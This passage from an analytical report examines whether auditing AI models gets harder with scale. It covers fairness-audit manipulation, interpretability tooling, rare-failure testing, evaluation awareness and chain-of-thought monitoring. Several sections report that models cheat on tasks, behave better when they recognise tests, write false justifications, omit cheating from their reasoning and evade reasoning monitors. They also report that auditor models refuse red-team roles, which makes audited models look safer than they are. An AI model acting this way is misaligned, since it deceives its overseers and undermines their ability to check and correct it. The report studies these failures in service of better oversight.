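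An auditor who doesn't know the model class has to allow for every pattern of answers, which leads to the same formula. A company with a very simple model can therefore force an auditor to do this just by keeping the model's design secret.

Few real model classes can fit every possible labeling of every possible input, so Godinot and colleagues extended the analysis to classes that can fit any labels on an audit-sized set and still accurately predict group membership elsewhere. Group membership matters because the company reaches the extreme gaps by approving one group and rejecting the other. For these classes, they proved a minimum spread, which shrinks as the predictions get worse. A company has less room to manipulate the result when its data reveal little about who belongs to which group.

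They also used a toy model to show what happens between the extremes. It stores the answers for a limited number of inputs and answers "no" to everything else, so its capacity depends on its memory. The table applies their formula to 300 people in group A and 700 in group B, after an auditor has queried 10% of each group and received only "no":

| Answers the model can store | Spread |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
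| 100 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 1.33 |
| 630 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.80 |

More memory weakens the audit guarantee until the model can store an answer for every unqueried person in the larger group. Beyond that, extra memory makes no difference.

### Experiments on small models

To test the link on ordinary models, Godinot and colleagues measured capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class can fit random labels. Take m inputs, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the model in the class that matches these labels best. Averaged over many rounds of coin tosses, the result is

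R = average of [largest value, over all h in H, of (1/m) × sum of σ_i × h(x_i)]

where σ_i is the random label of input x_i, and h(x_i) is the model's answer, also written as +1 or −1. Every match adds 1/m and every mismatch subtracts 1/m, so the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. A value of 1 means that the class can fit any random labels perfectly. A value of 0.2 means that its best model gets 60% of them right, and a value of 0 means that it does no better than guessing.

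They tested four families of models: linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. Each family has settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and each combination of family and settings counts as a separate class. They tried 500 combinations on three tabular datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts |
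|---|---|---|
| StudentPerf | 395 | Whether a student passes an exam |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Whether a defendant reoffends |
| AdultIncome | 22,268 | Whether a person earns at least $50,000 |

For each class, they queried a random 10% of the records, calculated the spread, and averaged it over 15 such audits. The spread increased with capacity on all three datasets. On StudentPerf and AdultIncome, some tree-based classes reached the maximum capacity of 1, and their spread came close to its upper limit. On COMPAS, no class had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was weaker.

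Capacity also depended on the amount of data. Linear models and perceptrons had a very low spread on the two larger datasets, whatever their settings. On StudentPerf, which has only 395 records, even simple models could fit much of the data and were harder to audit. So the same type of model can be easy to audit in one application and hard in another.

For each family, Godinot and colleagues also found the settings that gave the most accurate predictions on data not used for training, which is how a developer would normally choose them. On COMPAS and AdultIncome, however, these settings had fairly low capacity and a spread near zero, so an honest company would tend to pick a model that was already easy to audit. The result on StudentPerf was less clear, probably because the dataset is so small.

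A dishonest company could pick different settings with little loss of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues compared the most accurate settings in each family with those that produced the largest spread, and the loss was below 1 percentage point except for decision trees and linear models on StudentPerf. However, this compares the accuracy of the best model each choice of settings can produce, not of the model the company would switch to after the audit. A lender that approved everyone it could in one group and rejected everyone it could in the other would have a very large gap but a bad lending model. The spread includes such models, so it overstates what a company that wants accurate predictions is likely to do.

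### What this implies for growing compute

The theorem and experiments support a link between capacity and one kind of audit difficulty, but they are much weaker evidence that audits get steadily harder as training compute grows.

In these experiments, decision trees reached maximum capacity on a few hundred records, with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train any leading AI model. Godinot and colleagues also report Yan and Zhang's observation that models with a VC dimension above 1,600 already leave a large spread. The VC dimension, another measure of capacity, is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Even a linear model with 1,600 inputs has a VC dimension above 1,600. Training a network for longer doesn't raise its capacity. If a language model can already fit any answers to an audit-sized set of questions, a successor trained with five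 times the compute can't make the spread any larger.

The guarantee is also stricter than many auditors need, because it covers an auditor who checks a changed model only by repeating old queries. An auditor who draws a new random sample can estimate the new gap with another 770 applications per group, however large the model is. This works only if the auditor can return and the company answers truthfully, but neither condition depends on capacity.

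*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) raises a different objection to the original guarantee, calling it "overly restrictive" because the queries needed to secure it can determine nearly the whole model, leaving the company unable to make legitimate updates. In the paper's alternative, the company tells the auditor which class of models it wants to move to, and the auditor looks for models in that class with the same gap as the current model.

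The number of queries this takes rises in proportion to what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension, which counts only the patterns of answers that differ in how they treat the groups. For straight lines on a plane, three points have eight possible labelings, but only five differ in this way. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so capacity sets an upper limit on it. This is better evidence for a gradual link, since a more flexible replacement class can require more queries. But their experiments also used small models, replacing a logistic regression with a random forest or a small neural network.

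*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to language models. It estimated how much better a model ranked examples for one group than for another. The method trains two copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to match the audited model's answers so far, with one copy making this difference as large as possible and the other making it as small as possible. It then queries the audited model on the examples where the two copies disagree most.

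For a hate-speech detector, the method needed an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true difference, about 41 times fewer than the 5,956 needed by random sampling balanced across groups. But the detector was itself a version of BERT, with a bias the researchers had deliberately added. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which judged people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. At a looser tolerance of 0.05, it needed 148 instead of 212, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

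These savings don't contradict the theorem. Hartmann and colleagues estimated the model's current behavior and made no guarantee about later versions. Also, even if real language models are built in a way that would let them fit arbitrary labels, they tend to treat similar texts similarly, so one answer helps predict others. But the calculated range is reliable only if the copies of BERT can imitate the audited model, and they needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to do so.

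All of this work concerns averages over groups rather than rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in a million queries, an auditor would need about 3 million random queries, whatever the model's capacity.

### Data the company has not seen

A company can also cheat during the audit by giving the auditor different answers than it gives its users. Neither a large random sample nor knowledge of the model class prevents this. Ajarra and Basu's method with bias probes tolerates some false answers, provided the company falsifies each answer with a probability below one half.

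*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors collect their own labeled data, such as posts that a moderation system clearly ought to allow. The auditor checks whether the model's answers are both fair and about as accurate as a good model's would be. To hide unfairness, a company has to change some of the model's answers, and if this introduces too many errors, the auditor concludes that the company has cheated.

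The auditor has to keep the data private, because a company that knows the labels and the permitted error can look for a set of answers that passes both checks. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' analysis, the method can't detect the cheating, even with private data, if the correct labels show no gap between the groups. When the company changes its answers to close a gap, it also moves them closer to the auditor's labels, so they look more accurate.

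The experiments used census data, where models predicted whether people had jobs, and photographs of celebrities, where models predicted features such as whether a person was smiling. Each way of cheating used one of four standard methods for making models fairer, but applied it only to the audited answers. Companies could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was all of the model's unfairness.

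Larger audits helped only on easy tasks. When the task was to detect whether somebody was smiling, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 queries. In the other cases, a company could still hide some of the gap with 5,000 queries. Good models rarely give different answers about whether somebody is smiling, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Predicting employment is harder, and even an honest company's model makes enough mistakes that a dishonest company can pass off manipulation as ordinary error.

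More training compute could therefore make this kind of audit easier. If better models make fewer mistakes, auditors can lower the permitted error and leave less room for cheating. More compute won't help where the data don't contain the answer.

The main cost is collecting and labeling the data. The company sees the queries during the audit, so the auditor will probably need fresh data for the next one. The method also depends on an honest company's model passing the accuracy check, so an auditor with poor labels could accuse an honest company of cheating.

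### Cryptographic certificates

Godinot and colleagues suggest requiring companies to provide certificates, which can take a lot of work to produce but are easy to check. Many of these use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could prove that its model meets a fairness requirement while keeping the model and its training data secret.

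*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such systems. One, called Confidential-PROFITT, proves that a company trained a decision tree fairly. Another produces certificates based on the data a model receives after release. This matters because a proof about training protects users only if the company deploys the model it trained.

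The random-sampling theorem doesn't apply to certificates because the auditor doesn't have to infer the model's behavior from a few answers. But the company has to help run the cryptography, which can require much more computing. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider certificates more intrusive and technically restrictive than ordinary queries, and note that companies have not yet adopted them.

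Model size matters more here than for random sampling. In a related technique, the company runs its model on encrypted queries that it can't read. This takes at least one encrypted matrix multiplication for each layer of the model, and developers often have to replace some of the model's operations with approximations. A larger model therefore takes more computation to audit this way, even if it is no harder to audit statistically. An audit that used secure hardware could rely less on cryptography, but the auditor would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

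### Hidden queries

A company can target its cheating more precisely when it knows what the auditor is looking at. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which made its platform look cleaner than it was.

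Their remedy is an "oblivious" audit, which hides the queries inside a much longer list:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large list of candidate inputs.
2. The company runs its model on the whole list and commits to the answers with a cryptographic code, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval. This technique lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the database's owner learning which one.
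4. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample.

In an ordinary audit of 400 people, split equally between two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. In an oblivious audit, the company doesn't know which answers count, so it has to change answers throughout the list.

To catch these changes, the auditor includes some test queries for which it already knows the answers that ordinary users get. If the company changes m of n answers and the auditor has k test queries, the chance of catching at least one change is

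1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognize a given test query. For an oblivious audit, n is the length of the whole list. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculated the results for a company that wants to hide half of its model's gap, with 50 test queries and q = 0.8:

| Dataset and groups | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
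|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests. The candidate lists were twice as long as the samples, so changing four times as many answers only doubles the share of answers changed. The formula behind the figures for oblivious audits also gives a number of changes guaranteed to be enough, rather than the minimum needed. For COMPAS by race, a standard approximation of the sampling error suggests that about 94 changes would give the company its target 80% chance of passing. The chance of detection would then be about 75%, not much higher than in the ordinary audit.

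Small groups are a problem for either kind of audit. In the hate-speech data, the smaller group made up about 8% of the list and the gap was under one percentage point, so the company had to change very few answers.

The cryptography takes little computation. A list of about a million yes-or-no answers takes up 128 kilobytes, and retrieving an entry from a database of that size takes about a millisecond. The retrieval time doesn't depend on the size of the model, because the cryptography works on the stored answers. The company does have to run its model on every candidate, which takes more computation for a larger model, but it can do so without encryption.

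An oblivious audit needs the company's cooperation and a candidate list that resembles real use. Because the company knows the list, it could answer fairly for the people on it and treat everyone else differently. The auditor could then detect that users get different answers only through the test queries, whose answers it obtained separately.

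## Do larger models get harder to examine in practice?

The random-sampling theorem applies to auditors who can only query a model and want a guarantee about averages. Auditors also look inside networks, search for rare failures, and read the reasoning that many models now write before they answer. Only a few researchers have compared how hard this work is for models of different sizes, and most of those models were small.

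### Turning activations into features

As a language model processes a token, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for anything a person could name, because networks appear to spread each concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set.

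Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the following version at OpenAI:

z = the k largest entries of W₁(x − b), with all other entries set to zero

x′ = W₂z + b

Here x is the list of activations, z holds the strength of each feature, and x′ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make x′ as close to x as possible. Because only k features (32, for instance) can be active at once, each one tends to respond to a narrow kind of text. A researcher can then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

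A feature's label can easily be too broad. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers both phrases, so it scores well on a test that mostly checks for missed cases, even though the feature doesn't respond to other uses of the word. Gao and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also varied the size of the model under study, using a series of models that shared GPT-4's design and training method. With the number of features active at once (k) held fixed, larger models needed more features in total to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. This is the most direct evidence that examining a model's internals gets harder with size. But OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, so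 outsiders can't use the result to calculate the effort required per parameter.

The cost of an autoencoder rises faster than its number of features. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to n, so the total grows as

n × n^0.65 = n^1.65

Ten times as many features therefore require about 45 times as much compute. That figure is for a single layer, and larger models usually have more layers and more activations per layer.

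The largest autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. To see how much it missed, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. If training compute grows four to five times a year, it takes about a year and a half to grow tenfold. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, but that measure compares using the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether. Deleting them does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

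A month earlier, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but only 12 million of them were ever active in a sample of 10 million tokens. OpenAI reduced the share of inactive features to 7% by changing the training method. Anthropic studied only one model, so its results don't show how the resources needed change with model size.

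In August 2024, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of autoencoders. It covers every layer of Gemma 2's 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, but only some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. According to Synced (2024), the project produced more than 400 autoencoders, saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. That is at least 6e22 FLOP for three fairly small models.

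*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the next collection covered every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest model was no bigger than the largest in the previous collection. The same team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic has since tried translating activations directly into English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a pair of networks that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. One turns activations into a description, and the other is trained to recover the activations from that description alone. This saves people from labeling millions of features. However, training rewards descriptions that make the activations recoverable, whether or not they are true, so a fluent description may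 still be misleading. The work covered only one large model.

### Tracing one skill through Chinchilla

Researchers can look for the parts of a model responsible for one skill instead of mapping the whole model. Before 2023 they had mostly done this in small models, such as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 examined in one well-known study. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried it on Chinchilla, which is about 600 times larger.

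The researchers studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has worked out which answer is right. They mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on one question, replaced one component's output with the output it had produced on a question with a different correct letter, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards that letter.

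Chinchilla has 80 layers, with a total of 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. Just 45 of these components, 32 of them heads, accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to the correct answer letter. Patching all 45 together reproduced almost all of the model's performance, so the search itself worked on a model of this size.

Explaining what the components did was harder. Some attention heads seemed to pick out the "Nth item in a list". This explanation worked for the usual labels A to D, but it worked only partly when Lieberum and colleagues replaced them with random letters.

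The researchers couldn't compare model sizes because the smaller versions of Chinchilla lacked the skill of answering multiple-choice questions. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing among four options would, while the full model did so 68% of the time. An auditor who wants to practise on a small, cheap model would have the same difficulty with any skill that appears only in larger ones.

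### Single units in vision models

Researchers have compared sizes more directly in vision models, where people can judge what a unit responds to by looking at pictures. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw example images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

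People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were real photographs. Neither larger models nor larger training sets, which ranged from 1 million to 400 million images, made units easier to understand. The newest designs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. All scores fell sharply when the two new images differed less in how strongly they activated the unit.

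Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this test. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they repeated it for two of the models, replacing the strongly activating examples with nearly uninformative ones. Guessing should then give 50%, but people scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for the other, apparently by ruling out the wrong image. Subtracting these baselines reversed the two models' ranking, so differences of a few points between models in the original study mean little.

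Colin and colleagues used a different test, in which people clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active. Two of their six models differed mainly in size, with activation lists of 384 and 768 numbers. The larger scored 86 and the smaller 80.3, where chance is 50. The other four models were the larger size but trained in other ways, and they scored from 71 to 79.7. Training method therefore made more difference than size. A model's accuracy on other tasks didn't predict how understandable its features were.

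*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, an older type of vision model, were usually less interpretable by computed measures of clarity. This result also doesn't support the idea that larger models are harder to examine.

None of this suggests that the individual parts of a model get harder to read as it grows, but a larger model has more parts, so reading all of them takes more work. Kimi K3 also has more than 30,000 times as many parameters as the largest model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested.

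### How many trials a rare failure needs

Auditors who test behavior have a different problem with rare failures. Suppose a model fails in a share p of cases, and an auditor runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the auditor needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

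The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a recent test in which the security company Gray Swan gave AI agents opportunities to cheat on their tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time.

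| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 4.1% | 72 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

An auditor will often need more than 3/p trials. If the true failure rate is half of p, the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials is only 22%. After one failure, the auditor needs about 4.7/p trials in total to support the same claim.

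The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. What makes testing longer is a lower failure rate, so auditors need more trials for a better model if they want to confirm that it is better. Larger models also cost more to run, but the compute for short tests is modest. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, 30,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take

30,000 × 10,000 × 2 × 4.9 × 10^10 = 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP

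That is about three millionths of its pre-training compute. Checking 30,000 long answers for subtle failures is likely to be a much larger job.

Ordinary benchmark scores can hide these failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the test required correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

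Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. An auditor who needs to know whether a system is dependable should therefore measure consistency directly.

Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models included both leading ones and cheaper, faster ones, but their developers don't publish most of the sizes, so the gap can't be plotted against parameter count. The questions started from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use. Google says in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made significant progress on the questions in six months.

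### Recognizing a test

The 3/p rule assumes that a model behaves the same way on test cases as on real ones. That assumption fails if the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research found that removing signs of test recognition from models' written reasoning increased covert misbehavior, and adding them reduced it.

Two studies measured whether larger models recognize tests more often, and their results conflict. Both used a probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates prompts signaling a test from prompts signaling ordinary use. To build one, researchers run the model on 203 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt of each kind, and take the difference between the average activations for the two groups. They then score 400 new prompts by how far the activations point in that direction.

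The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen prompt of one kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They found that models' recognition of being evaluated rose with size along a power law. But they left out the Qwen family, which didn't follow the pattern, citing reports that Qwen models had seen some test material in training. They also found that changing the prompt template for one 20-billion-parameter model substantially changed its score.

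Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put Qwen back and tested more sizes within a family. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test:

| Model | Parameters | Best probe (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
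| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

With 400 prompts, an accuracy between about 45% and 55% is consistent with guessing. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. As model size increased, recognition fluctuated in Qwen and fell steadily in Gemma 2. The strongest probe signal came from a model with 1 billion parameters, but that model did no better than chance when asked. Manek found no sign that Qwen had memorized the test prompts, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

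Both studies reported each model's score at its best layer. Larger models usually have more layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck. This could explain some of the rise that Chaudhary and colleagues found, but not the fall in Gemma 2.

The layer with the clearest signal also varied with model size. It was near the end of the network in the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, but within the first few layers in the two largest. An auditor who applied a probe from a small model at the same relative depth in a large one could miss the signal.

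Neither study went beyond 70 billion parameters, and the results for leading models don't isolate size. thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's latest model recognizes tests much more often than earlier ones, but Google changed more than the model's size. OpenAI measured how often six of its models wrote that they suspected a test. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the rate was 57% to 83.7% in one evaluation and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of its coding agent, where the suspicions were false alarms.

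Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test can also miss many cases. When Anthropic translated the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text, it found signs that the model recognized it was being tested more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned a test.

### What written reasoning adds

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, as well as an answer. These steps may include an explicit plan to cheat. Newer models can therefore be easier to audit in this respect than smaller, older ones that gave only an answer, provided the written steps reflect what determined the answer.

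A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

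These percentages may overstate the problem. According to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

Training can also remove useful evidence from a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for cheating accidentally reached the model's reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model. According to figures from Google's longer safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of cheating that the model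 didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of cheating tracked actual cheating, the amount that an auditor could see in the text changed by a factor of

1.26 × (1 − 0.364) / (1 − 0.112) = 0.90

An auditor who counted only admitted cheating would have seen a 10% improvement while cheating rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention cheating less. thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors. He also reports that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

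Larger models may also be harder to audit because they have more control over their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covers a test of whether models can shape their reasoning on request, such as by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. Larger open-weight models had more control, but reinforcement learning reduced control by more than a factor of ten. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists only two pairs of open-weight models that differ in size, Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. Over these ranges, training appears to affect control much more than size does.

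### Auditing with other models

Stronger models can also do some of the auditor's work. Researchers can measure this with an auditing game, in which they train a hidden behavior into a model and ask others to find it. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams found the model's hidden tendency to exploit flaws in its reward, according to *AuditBench* (2026). With only four teams, the true success rate could be from about 19% to 99%. Other researchers then replaced the teams with AI agents so that they could repeat the game many times. AuditBench extends this to a range of hidden behaviors and training methods, to compare how well different tools find the behaviors.

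*ANCHOR* (2026) describes several automated auditors already in use. Anthropic used auditing agents before releasing Claude Opus 4. In another system, Petri, one model invents scenarios, holds long conversations with the audited model, and simulates the tools it tries to use. This makes it much easier to run many trials.

But an automated auditor can also fail without anybody noticing. ANCHOR's developers wanted auditors that would play malicious users and try to get coding agents to cause serious harm, but found that existing auditors either refused or couldn't bring out the harmful behavior. This made the audited models look safer than they were. If the models used as auditors refused more often, the problem would get worse, even if they also became more capable.

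In a simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute tested how often GPT-6.2 Astra could spot rule violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It caught 81% of the violations from the actions alone. When it also received the full written reasoning, it caught only 49%, Exame reports. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the drop. The institute warned that models from one family may share blind spots. A plausible excuse in the written reasoning might also have misled the monitor. In other tests, reading the reasoning sometimes helped, so this result doesn't settle whether monitors should see it.

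### Are the tools keeping up?

Public tools for completely mapping a model's internals have fallen behind model size. Google DeepMind's open collections of these tools covered models of up to 27 billion parameters in both 2024 and 2025, and by 2026 the largest open-weight model, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters per token. Still, the larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and the compute an autoencoder needs rises faster than its number of features. A complete map will therefore probably take more compute as models grow, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how fast the amount will rise.

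Auditors rarely need a complete account of how a model works. The Chinchilla study used existing tools to find the parts of a large model behind one skill, and a probe takes almost no compute to build once the auditor has the activations. For such targeted work, there is no good evidence that difficulty grows nearly as fast as training compute.

No one seems to have measured how the success rate of behavioral audits changes with model size. The published success rates come from different models, tasks and auditors, so they can't be combined to show a trend. Researchers could test this by training the same hidden behavior into several sizes of one model family, giving the same auditor the same budget for each, and comparing success rates. Repeating the test with each new generation of auditor would show whether the tools improve faster than the models get harder to audit.

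## Can outside auditors keep up with the size and number of models?

### Who trains the models and who can study them

Universities used to train most of the largest machine-learning models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* covers 650 notable models and counts a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. University laboratories trained about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams with only company researchers trained about 81% of the large models in 2022.

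The paper argues that outsiders will scrutinize models less as a result. Companies test their own products, but they may test too little, because customers and regulators understand the risks poorly and the first company to release a product gains an advantage. University researchers are more independent and share more of their work. The paper estimates from a sample of 94 conference papers introducing new models that all-industry teams publish their code about 49% of the time and all-academic teams about 81%.

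This claim about scrutiny is a prediction, because the paper counted who trains models and not how often outsiders find faults in them. The paper also shows that academics readily study models that companies have trained. Google released BERT in 2018, and the number of papers about BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching about 3% of all papers there.

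Companies have since become more dominant. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, 87 (92%) came from companies, five from companies and universities together, and one from universities alone. The 92% can't be compared directly with the earlier 81%, because it covers all notable models and not only the large ones. A model can also now qualify as notable through its cost or number of users, which favors companies.

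Open-weight models are the strongest counterexample to the argument about scrutiny, because anyone with enough hardware can run them and examine their internals. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Running them is expensive but not prohibitively so. At $3 per chip-hour, the recommended minimum of 64 chips for Kimi K3 would cost about $4,600 a day.

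But open weights reveal little about how a developer trained the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Studying an open model also can't show whether a closed one from another company has the same faults.

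Public computing centers can fill some of this gap. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Training that model, Apertus, took 6.7e24 FLOP, a little over 1% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, which came out the same summer. When *The Compute Divide* was written, the largest self-supervised model from an academic team had used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industrial model. Public computing has therefore let outsiders train models with much more compute than before, but still only about a hundredth of what frontier models use.

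### What it costs to test a model

An auditor can test a model using only about two operations per active parameter for each token the model processes, whereas a researcher who wants to reproduce the model has to repeat its training computation.

Under the square-root rule from the Chinchilla study, a model with 4 to 5 times the training compute has 2.0 to 2.2 times the parameters. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, costs for the largest models grow as follows:

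| Task | Growth in compute per year | Growth in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the model | 4 to 5× | 2.7 to 3.4× |
| Running a fixed test on it | 2.0 to 2.2× | 1.3 to 1.5× |

The testing cost could grow even more slowly for mixture-of-experts models. But auditors change their tests, and many now test agents, which may take dozens of steps on one task and process far more text than a model answering a single question.

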